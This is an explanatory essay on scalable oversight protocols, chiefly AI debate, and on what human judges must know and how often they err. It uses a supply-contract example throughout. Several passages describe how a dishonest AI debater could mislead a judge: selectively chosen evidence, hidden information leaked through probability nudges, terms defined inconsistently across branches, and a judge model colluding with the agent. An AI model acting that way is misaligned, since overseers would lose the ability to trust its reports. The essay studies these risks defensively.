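# Specifying what human overseers must know in scalable oversight protocols

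## Oversight protocols and the knowledge they ask of people

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. The problem first arises in training, where developers train language models partly by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes the task as providing accurate feedback when human judges have limited skills and time. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano et al.), an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying for each answer based on how good it looks to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to be lazy or wrong wherever a layperson won't notice. A model that knows more physics than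 any human would have the same incentive.

People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise good performance of others that they cannot do themselves, such as a simulated robot's backflip. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a harder case, in which even a finished and fully explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Oversight protocols are meant for that case. A protocol is a fixed procedure that sets out which AI systems contribute, what the person sees, and how a decision follows. The overseer is the person whose judgement the protocol relies on. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that these methods "all bottom out in a human whose judgement can fail". A knowledge assumption is a statement of what the overseer must know, believe or be able to do for the protocol to work.

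### Debate, consultancy and recursive oversight

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards one system at the other's expense. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument through what may be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and if both debaters choose their best reply at every turn, that line is evidence about the whole tree. In the mathematical idealisation, where a fast algorithm replaces the judge, perfect play settles any question in PSPACE, the class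 of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an exponential amount of time. A judge of the same power who sees only one answer and one supporting argument can settle only questions in the smaller class NP. For real judges, the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge may question it. No opponent contradicts the consultant, so the judge has to think of the objections. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and gave the consultant a 50 per cent chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where one unreliable expert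 faces one non-expert. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in roughly the judge's position.

Recursive oversight covers any protocol that splits a hard judgement into easier ones and combines the results, often with AI help at each level. Iterated amplification, the standard example, assumes that a person who cannot answer a question can still break it into subquestions and combine their answers to answer the original. The model answers the subquestions, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. Factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a close relative of debate, has a human divide a difficult task until each piece takes a manageable time. The questions at the lowest level, which the human answers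 directly, are called leaf questions. Debate usually has leaf questions too, because the debaters keep narrowing their dispute and the judge rules only on the last piece. But basic amplification requires the person to know more than debate does, because the person must both divide the question and combine the answers, while in debate the AI systems choose how to divide it.

### Soundness and completeness

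Researchers describe a protocol's guarantees using two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A protocol is sound if the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whatever the prover (here, the AI) does. It is complete if the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly defended, with at least a stated probability. A protocol needs both properties, because a verifier that rejected every claim would be sound but would never accept a true one.

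Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the definition for debate. Debater A argues that the answer to a question x is yes, debater B argues that it is no, and a verifier V applies the rules and may put questions to people. In the mathematics a function stands in for those people, the human-judgement oracle, which returns the human's answer to any question put to it. For two numbers c and s with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, the protocol has

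- completeness c if, whenever the correct answer is yes and A plays the prescribed honest strategy, V outputs yes with probability at least c against every possible strategy for B;
- soundness s if, whenever the correct answer is no and B plays the prescribed honest strategy, V outputs yes with probability at most s against every possible strategy for A.

So in debate "whatever the AI does" covers the dishonest side only. The definition promises nothing about a debate between two liars.

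The output of V depends on people's answers, so worse answers make c and s worse even if the AI systems stay the same. Zhang and colleagues make this explicit for a single AI system and a person who sometimes carries out a check wrongly. In their protocol, the person accepts a claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. They prove that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chances that the AI responds adequately and the human checks correctly, provided that the budget of rounds allows enough checks. In a review of ten checks where the AI always responds well and the person gets each check right 95 per cent of the time, the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. Human error also weakens soundness. If each check on its own would let a false claim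 through half the time, ten of them would let it through about once in a thousand. If the person also misreads one result in ten, the worst case rises to 0.6 to the tenth power, or about six in a thousand. Adding checks reduces the worst-case probability of accepting a false claim, but it also reduces the guaranteed probability of accepting a true one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that running a debate several times and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. This corrects random errors, but it does little when a judge misunderstands a word, since the same judge will misunderstand it in every run.

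### Four kinds of knowledge

"Human judgement" refers loosely to several things a protocol may need, and a judge can have some but not others.

The most obvious knowledge a protocol asks of people is the answer to a particular question. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters can settle how many prime numbers lie below some huge number by narrowing their disagreement to smaller and smaller ranges until it concerns a single number. The judge must then be able to say whether that number is prime. Buhl and colleagues make an assumption of this kind, "good human input", in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. They assume that human inputs reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people actually judge.

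A judge may also need the ability to carry out a check whose result nobody knows beforehand. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one line of a very long proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree on whether the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that the disputed statement follows from the other three, because this requires only the ability to follow an inference through unfamiliar words. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find that uncomfortable, and they leave open whether people are good at following such inferences.

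Judges also need to know the rules of the procedure. In the original debate game, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Human debating competitions instead penalise a speaker who leaves a point unanswered. A judge who applies that rule to the debate game will reward whichever debater makes the most points, and short debates will stop being informative. Rules about when to stop matter too. In 33 per cent of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had ended the session after a single round or straight after switching answers, so the debaters had no chance to reply to the judge's final reasoning.

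Finally, a protocol may depend on what the judge believes about the AI systems. Barnes and colleagues tell their judges that both debaters are trying to persuade them and that exactly one is trying to make true claims. A judge who catches one debater in a deliberate lie can therefore conclude that the other is the honest one. The 2018 game doesn't guarantee that exactly one debater is honest, since both may choose the same answer, so a judge who assumed it could infer far too much from one exposed lie. Evaluators' beliefs about the system under evaluation can also bias their judgements, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) tests simple interventions against this.

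Papers seldom state these assumptions explicitly, but *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does so for a protocol with two AI consultants. If the consultants end in agreement, the judge adopts their answer with probability at least 1 − ε_agr. If they still disagree, the judge picks one of their two answers with probability at least 1 − ε_dis. Both ε terms are small. Writing the assumption out makes its limits easy to see. It has the judge adopt an agreed answer even when both consultants are wrong, and it does not require the judge to pick the better answer when they disagree. It assumes that the judge follows the procedure and trusts the consultants, but not that the judge knows anything about the subject.

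### A supply contract before a busy judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with legal drafting, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Nobody can afford to have experts read every long contract a model drafts, so the researchers want protocols that show a human rater a small, fixed number of sentences however long the document is.

The following sections use a similar example throughout. A company has signed a 200-page supply contract and wants to know whether it lets the supplier raise prices without notice. Debater A says it does, and debater B says it doesn't. Both debaters have the full text, but the judge only has time to read a few clauses. Michael and colleagues put their judges in a similar position with short stories. The debaters could quote at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story per round, and these quotes were the only parts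 of the story the judges saw.

Suppose A opens by quoting clause 14, which lets the supplier revise its price list at any time. The judge has to know that the quotation is genuine before using it. This is knowledge of the rules, and the protocol has to give the judge grounds for it. Irving and colleagues say that debate only works if the revealed material "cannot be a lie", and in the story experiments the software highlighted verbatim quotations so that judges could rely on them.

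B answers with clause 31, under which no change to the "commercial terms" takes effect until thirty days after written notice. To show that this covers prices, B also quotes clause 1, which includes the price list in the commercial terms. To check this, the judge must trace the defined term from one clause to another and back to clause 14. This is clerical work, but people do make mistakes in it.

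A replies that Schedule 6 exempts price changes from clause 31 and that, in any case, buyers in this trade expect prices to move. B quotes the schedule to show that it exempts only fuel surcharges, but doesn't address buyers' expectations. A judge who knows that one exposed flaw is enough will count this exchange for B, while one used to debating competitions may mark B down for leaving the second point unanswered.

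The remaining leaf question is whether clause 14, which says "at any time", is compatible with clause 31, which says thirty days after notice. They would be compatible if the supplier may announce a new price at any time but must wait thirty days before charging it. The judge has to know the answer, and further quotations may not supply it.

The remaining gap, which is the easiest to miss, is that B is right only if nothing else in the 200 pages overrides clause 31. A quotation can prove only that a clause exists, so the judge has to infer that there is no overriding clause from A's failure to produce one. That inference is good only if A has searched the whole contract, would recognise an overriding clause, and is trying to win. The judge therefore has to believe three things about an AI system that the contract gives no evidence for.

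### Why an unstated assumption matters

Suppose a court would read clauses 14 and 31 together, but this judge takes "at any time" to mean "with immediate effect". The debaters do everything right and narrow the dispute to the two clauses, but the judge finds for A, so the protocol accepts a false claim. This does not contradict the theorems about debate because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, formal analyses treat the human judgements as defining what is correct. The "correct" answer is the one that a prescribed procedure reaches when it consults the human wherever the instructions call for judgement. A reading of the whole contract that used this judge's answer at every step would also have ended in A's favour. The proof shows that a short debate reaches the same answer as the long reading, but a court could still reject that answer.

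Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that human judgement is fallible and that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. They allow for people who answer with some randomness, but leave open what happens when the answers to some questions are simply wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that current protocols assume a single human can judge every subtask clearly and correctly, while experts will still disagree about some subtasks. They still expect decomposition to help wherever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but warn that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A judge's error rate on randomly chosen clauses of the contract could therefore be far lower than the error rate on the clause that a trained debater chooses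 to dispute.

Stating the assumption at least makes it testable. Someone can show clauses 14 and 31 to fifty purchasing managers and count how many read them as a court would. If the assumption is only implied by the word "oracle", nobody knows to run that test, and the theorem seems to cover the purchasing manager already.

A judge who reaches the correct verdict can also be misled about other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that many different arguments can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for their side effects. In their model of debate, the extra information that a debater passes to the judge can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round carries very little. B could win the contract debate fairly while choosing, from the clauses that support its case, the ones that make the supplier look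 predatory. The judge would be right about the notice period but might then cancel a good contract.

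## The human as a source of answers in debate

A debate about a contract, for example, may come down to whether the judge thinks "at any time" and "thirty days after written notice" can both hold. Mathematical models of debate replace the judge with a function that supplies the answer. In the first model, from 2018, this function is a fast algorithm. Since 2023 it has usually been an oracle, which the other parties can query but cannot inspect. The choice of function affects what the judge has to know and what the debaters have to know about the judge.

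### Debate and PSPACE

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, a debate ends when one side resigns because it believes no further statement could change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide. In their holiday example, a judge might be sure of Bali after the opening answers and sure of Alaska once the passport comes up, each time before hearing a relevant fact in the next statement. So even in this simple game, the debaters have to predict how further statements would affect the judge.

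In the mathematical version, the judge is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially. H reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs yes or no. With no debaters, the answer is H(q), which covers the questions in the class P. If one system may offer supporting evidence x, the answer is yes when H(q, x) is yes for some x. This covers NP, which contains questions like a large sudoku, where finding a solution may be hard but checking one is easy. With an opponent, the answer is yes when there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is yes. Longer debates add further layers of "there is" and "for every". Debate covers PSPACE when the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question.

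PSPACE limits memory but not time, so it includes some enormously long computations. A machine with 300 bits of memory can pass through 2³⁰⁰ states before it repeats one, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One PSPACE problem is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly. Another is simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as its state at any moment has a short description.

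The narrowing that settles the prime-counting dispute also works for a long simulation. Suppose Alice claims to know the state after a billion steps. She must also state what it was after half a billion. If her final state is wrong, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After about 30 rounds they disagree over a single step. The judge, H, can check it by knowing the rule for one step, without knowing anything about the rest of the run.

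The debaters need to know much more, since Bob can only pick the faulty half if he knows the true state at the midpoint. For an exponentially long simulation, even an honest debater may have to do an exponentially long computation. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed to remove this requirement, because real debaters have limited computing power and a dishonest debater gains an advantage whenever refuting a claim takes more computation than the honest one can do.

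### A computation that consults people

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the verifier needs much less. The protocol starts from a computation M, which one can think of as instructions in ordinary language for answering a question x. Some instructions are mechanical, such as looking up a definition. Others require judgement, and for those M queries the human-judgement oracle O. The oracle takes a question of up to l bits and returns yes or no. It can also represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Running M from start to finish and recording the result of every step would produce a transcript of T entries, the last of which is the answer.

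That would take far too many human judgements for a long document. Instead, A claims that the answer is yes, B disputes it, and they debate as follows.

1. A writes out the whole transcript, filling in what it expects people to say wherever M consults them.
2. B names one entry that it considers wrong, together with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the disputed one. If M consults people at that step, the verifier puts the question to a real person. A wins if the entry is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

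If the correct answer is yes, A can write the true transcript, and B will find no error in it. If the correct answer is no, a transcript ending in yes must contain at least one entry that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and B can find it by running M itself. The human answers at most one question, however large T is. The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T and the verifier's to l log T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this protocol debate with cross-examination. The verifier may read the transcript selectively, and the parties may question independent copies of a debater, which cannot coordinate their answers.

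During training, the debaters predict what people would say instead of querying O, so only the verifier's questions take human time. After training, nobody asks a human, and users trust A's output unless B objects.

For the supply contract, M might list every clause that lets the supplier change prices and compare each with every other clause and schedule, looking up defined terms. For each pair, it would ask a person whether the second clause limits the first. It would answer yes if some clause allows price changes and nothing requires notice. A is defending yes, so it has to state in its transcript that clause 31 does not limit clause 14. B points to that entry. The verifier shows the judge both clauses, along with the earlier entry recording that clause 1 includes the price list in the commercial terms, and asks whether the notice period applies. The judge says that it does, so B wins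 after one question. If A had misreported clause 1, B could have pointed to that entry, and the verifier could have checked the wording without asking the judge.

This also helps with clauses that nobody quotes. A must record a result for every comparison, so A can hide a clause only by recording a false entry. But the verifier checks only the entries that B challenges. If B misses the false entry, A wins and the judge never learns of it.

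People don't all give the same answers, so in a second version of the protocol O answers each question at random, with a fixed probability of yes. A states this probability at each step, and the debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither can control, to decide whether the entry becomes yes or no. If B objects, the verifier asks the question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the probability A stated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a literature review on caffeine and learning, where A predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in some study. A wins if the share of people asked who find one is close enough to three quarters. The debate settles how people would answer, but they may be wrong about whether the study is flawed.

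Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on how much they can change the result: if every probability in O shifts by at most δ, the probability that M outputs yes shifts by less than K times δ. The protocol then has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The number of human answers depends on K but not on T, so it is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the document. For K = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though a more careful proof could presumably reduce this a great deal.

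### What the judge and the debaters must know

Since people's answers define correctness, the random version needs a rule for cases where people disagree. The correct answer is yes if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. For probabilities in between, the theorem guarantees nothing about the debate. If purchasing managers split evenly over clauses 14 and 31, for example, M outputs yes with probability 1/2, which falls in that range.

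In the model, the human must also be able to answer wherever the dispute ends up. O is a function of the question alone, so a person must be able to answer from the few lines shown, and the answer must not depend on the debate that led there. That may fail for the contract, since a court might consider the two companies' earlier dealings, which M would then have to include in the question. The theorems also apply only where a person with enough time could have checked the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this limitation among their open problems, because a very capable system may reach conclusions for which no such transcript exists.

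Finally, the debaters must know what the human would say. If the judge reads "at any time" as "with immediate effect", an honest B predicts this and doesn't challenge A's entry, because the challenge would fail. Honesty in this model means faithfulness to the judge's answers. In the random version, the honest strategy also has to estimate each probability to within 1/(1,200K), so for K = 1 a debater must predict the share of people who would say yes to within a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much about what AI systems can do, and they ask whether an approximate copy of O would be enough.

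### Why the proofs must hold for any oracle

Complexity theory already had powerful ways to check long computations with a single untrusted prover. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE statement. The PCP theorem shows how to encode a proof so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a meaningful check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that neither theorem holds once the computation can query a black box.

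Suppose a prover claims that people would approve all of a million sentences, when in fact exactly one is unacceptable. If the verifier can only ask people about individual sentences, and asks about a thousand chosen at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of finding the unacceptable one. The classical theorems avoid this problem by rewriting the computation as algebra, so that a single false entry shows up almost everywhere. But this requires having the program that produces the entries, and nobody has such a program for human judgement.

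A proof relativizes if it still works when every party gains access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle's answers are. The doubly-efficient protocol relativizes because B names the bad sentence, which works however people form their opinions. The theorem therefore requires no assumptions about human psychology, and it applies equally to a court, a purchasing manager and a fixed table of coin flips. For the same reason, it cannot use anything known about people, such as a tendency to judge short questions more reliably than long ones.

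### Counting the bits a judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort in bits. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect, in the input and the debate transcript together, to decide f correctly. Their model has no human oracle, and the debaters again have unlimited computing power. The main theorem is

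PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) },

where n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with one addition, a reference table of moderate size prepared in advance for each input length. So everything that debate can efficiently decide, it can decide with a verifier who reads only logarithmically many bits.

The proof applies cross-examination to the verifier's own computation. Any polynomial-time verifier can be written as a circuit of m simple logic gates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The new verifier reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits. No verifier can do much better. One that reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, can depend on at most 2^ℓ places, so a function that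 depends on every bit of its n-bit input requires reading at least log₂ n bits. Choosing the places at random saves at most about three bits.

The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, whatever the complexity of the problem. That is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The upper bound depends on the size of the verifier's circuit, but is still only 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates.

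However, 40 of those 43 bits are an address. The verifier looks up whether the gate at that address is an AND or an OR, then checks the other three bits against that gate's rule. But in the contract, a single bit might record that a court would read clauses 14 and 31 together. Anyone can read that bit, but checking it takes legal training, and the bit count doesn't reflect the difference in effort. Counting questions to O, as the doubly-efficient protocol does, comes closer to measuring human effort, though a question about a comma still counts the same as one about a doctrine of contract law. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the bit count, and whether a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

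### When the debaters can't check everything

Doubly-efficient debate saves human time by having B go through the entire computation, which soon becomes impossible when claims depend on other claims. If a claim depends on 99 subclaims, and each of those on 99 more, for three levels, there are 970,299 leaf questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which B, or Bob, can sample instead.

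In one example, a modelling assumption counts as justified if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose Alice lists two thirds of the papers as meeting this standard. If the assumption is unjustified, she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of her list. Bob therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry by picking a paper from the list at random. But if Alice lists only 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it can fall to one in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

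Fractional block sensitivity makes this precise for any rule that combines subclaims into a conclusion. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, such that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority, 50 for the narrow one, and n for a conclusion that needs all n of its subclaims to be true. The protocol sets a limit ρ on the sensitivity. At each level, Alice splits the current claim and states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that the sensitivity exceeds ρ or picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. After d levels, the human judges the subclaim that Alice and Bob have reached.

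If Alice's original answer is wrong, each run catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is one in 64, so about 300 runs catch a false claim 99 per cent of the time. Each run may end in a question to a person, so the protocol requires much more human input than doubly-efficient debate. It requires much less of Bob, who needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims but not which of them are false. An honest Alice still has to know the right answers.

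The guarantee holds for each question, and honest play is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does. An earlier protocol for the same class of problems, prover-estimator debate (2025), guaranteed soundness only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on a given decomposition if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and the leaf questions are distinct, Bob and the judge together need a number of oracle queries proportional to ρ^d. Doubly-efficient debate asks a person only one question, but this doesn't contradict the bound because Bob's predictions of human answers also count as queries. Doing substantially better would require relaxing the black-box assumption. Single-prover proofs exist for oracles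 with extra structure, but using the classical methods in full would essentially require someone to "read the code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

In the contract example, the claim that nothing overrides clause 31 depends on every other clause being harmless. If its defender argues this clause by clause over a thousand clauses, the claim has a sensitivity of about a thousand, so the defender loses under a sensitivity limit of 4 even if the claim is true. The opposite claim has a sensitivity of 1 because it can rest on one overriding clause. The limit hardly matters for a single contract, because an AI debater can read a thousand clauses and doubly-efficient debate is enough. Auditing a million contracts for the absence of some clause would be harder.

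### Correct verdicts with side effects

The side effects that Holland and colleagues warn about can arise in the random version of doubly-efficient debate, because A's reported probabilities only have to be accurate to within a tolerance. In their model, A shifts each probability up or down by Δ, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. If Δ is small enough, A's chance of winning against an honest opponent hardly changes. But the information the judge could extract about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact is fully revealed.

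This channel is slow. For K = 1, the theorem covers nudges of up to 1/2,400, and at that size Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. An example in the appendix seems more worrying for ordinary debates. In it, an algorithm searches a list for any valid item, and one half of the list contains three times as many valid items as the other. Whichever item it returns is correct, but an observer who guesses that it came from the richer half will be right three times out of four, even though nobody has nudged anything. A debater's choice among true pieces of evidence can give away information in the same way, starting in the first round.

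Holland and colleagues propose letting B object to a persistent drift over a window of W rounds, which exposes nudges smaller by a factor of √W. The verifier then has to consult the oracle about every round in the window, which uses up the human time the protocol was meant to save. The remedy also works only against this kind of nudging and does not restrict the choice of evidence.

### Whether the debaters learn the answers

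All these theorems describe debaters that have already learned to play. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that debate is meant as a training method, and that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. They also doubt that PSPACE describes the advantage AI systems will have. They think a system that seems to solve intractable problems has more likely learned regularities in the world that people haven't.

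In one model of debate, questions arrive one at a time. A Proposer gives an answer, a Responder attacks it, and a verifier announces a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible verifiers but not which one they face, and nobody tells them the true answers. In this setting, judging each debater by its worst-case number of losses, as earlier formalisations suggest, can fail completely.

In one example, the same question is repeated every round. The Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, meaning the verdict is the correct answer whatever the Responder says. With the other, the verdict is whatever the Responder replies. The Proposer doesn't know which argument is decisive, starts with a random choice, and changes it only after a loss. The Responder might face the right answer and the decisive argument in every round and always lose, so all its strategies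 are equally good by the worst-case measure, including always agreeing with the Proposer. If it does always agree, there is a one-quarter probability that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, never loses, and stays wrong forever. If the Responder's score counts only losses it could have avoided, it learns to contradict the Proposer, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

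Rewarding a Responder for the rounds it actually wins would probably discourage this habit of agreeing, so the example is better evidence about the worst-case measure than about debate. But changing the measure doesn't always help. In a second example, debaters who minimise their worst-case avoidable losses can still be wrong on half of all questions, while two debaters who cooperate to learn from the verifier make at most one mistake. These small examples, with two possible arguments per turn, show that opposition can hinder learning, but not how often it would do so with language models.

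Lechner and colleagues also find that learning through debate is fragile when the judge errs. For any d, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most d mistakes when the judge is perfect. On the same problems, k misjudged rounds force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.

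## Assumptions about how often human answers are wrong

In the theorems about debate, the human's answers are correct by definition. To show that a real system is safe, a developer also needs a claim about how often human answers are wrong. Buhl and colleagues make such a claim a condition of the safety case sketch they wrote for the UK AI Security Institute.

### Good human input in a safety case

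The sketch concerns a language-model agent that does AI research inside a company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The company trains the agent by debate and has to argue that the agent's answers are mostly true. To do this, the company compares the agent with M, a computation too large to run, which would produce every possible argument and counterargument and consult a judge at the end of every branch. The company has to show that the agent gives nearly the same outputs as M, and that M's outputs are mostly true.

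M's outputs can only be as good as its judges. In practice, a model that imitates people does the judging, so "good human input" requires both that the human judgements have bounded systematic error relative to reality and that the imitation has bounded systematic error relative to the human judgements. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training.

To test the claim about people, the sketch suggests trial debates. Researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers in a field like mathematics, and elsewhere they can at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable or show familiar biases. The sketch lists three reasons this evidence could be insufficient: nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, and judges may have biases that nobody has discovered.

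The claim about the imitation fails if the judge model deliberately misrepresents people, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The judge model doesn't need superhuman abilities, so a developer might use tests of its ability to deceive and plan to show that it can't do this. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether that argument would work for a very capable judge model.

Accurate answers at the leaves don't guarantee a true conclusion. A debater could define a term differently in different branches. In the contract, "price" might include fuel surcharges only in the branches where that helps the debater. Each judge sees one branch and answers correctly under the definition given there, but the combined argument is invalid. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but the sketch instead relies on prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with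 Prover-Estimator Debate*), which doesn't penalise such inconsistencies.

Prover-estimator debate also requires stability, meaning that small shifts in the probabilities fed into M don't change its output. This gives little protection against systematic error, because a misread clause completely reverses one answer and doesn't change the others.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish. They restrict the agent to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, partly because they expect less systematic bias in people's answers to these, though reasoning failures would remain. One remedy they suggest is letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

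### Errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving works out a version of that remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for UK AISI. He writes H for the human-judgement oracle and lets its answers vary at random. Ideally, M would give safe results even when it consulted real people with all their errors. It could see through random noise by asking enough questions, but it could get around a systematic error only by asking different ones. Irving considers this a lot to ask. More realistically, a developer would have a computation that is safe if people make no systematic errors, plus an assumption that limits those errors. His candidate assumption is:

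H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from μ,

where μ is a probability distribution over questions. The assumption leaves open which questions people get wrong. Irving wants it to be plausible in advance, testable by experiment and useful in a proof, so finding the right version takes both cognitive science and theory.

In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions, but a question drawn from μ must have at most probability ε of being marked. Whenever the debate consults the human on a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other.

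Suppose the assumption holds and Alice defends a false statement. People get at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong, so Bob can mark exactly those and correct each answer. The debate then proceeds as if people made no errors, and Bob wins. Therefore, if Bob knows where people go wrong, Alice can win only with true statements.

But Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with wrong ones. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that still works when any ε-fraction of questions are answered wrongly, so she may lose even when the statement is true.

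In the contract case, suppose μ gives equal weight to a thousand questions about pairs of clauses and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. Alice argues that the supplier must give notice. If her argument depends on how clauses 14 and 31 fit together, Bob can rewrite that answer and win. To be safe, she would need eleven arguments that are each sufficient alone and have no questions in common, and few contracts repeat a point often enough to support that many.

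A full description of R would have to cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to take a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters see the question. To find out whether R marks some question, the verifier asks Cliff, then resets him so that he remembers nothing. The verifier also samples questions from μ to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance. Building up his rule gradually during the debate might help, but different branches can ask overlapping questions, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowance among them. He is also not confident about what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, in which case Bob could exploit only sets of questions he can describe efficiently.

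### Choosing the distribution and the error rate

The meaning of ε depends on μ, which could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the human. Irving warns that the two can be "super different". Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up less than a fraction ε of the natural distribution, and people could get most of these wrong without violating an assumption about that distribution.

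Researchers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters. But it changes as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards.

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving replied that a larger team with more expertise and time will sometimes give more accurate answers, and that comparing ordinary answers with theirs provides some evidence about ε if μ is known. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

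The comparison with a better team can reveal hurried reading or missing expertise, but not a mistake that the team shares. Choosing ε to keep the protocol useful gives no evidence about human error. If the protocol stops being useful when ε is above 2 per cent, and people are wrong 5 per cent of the time, the developer will choose a value below 2 per cent and the guarantee will no longer hold.

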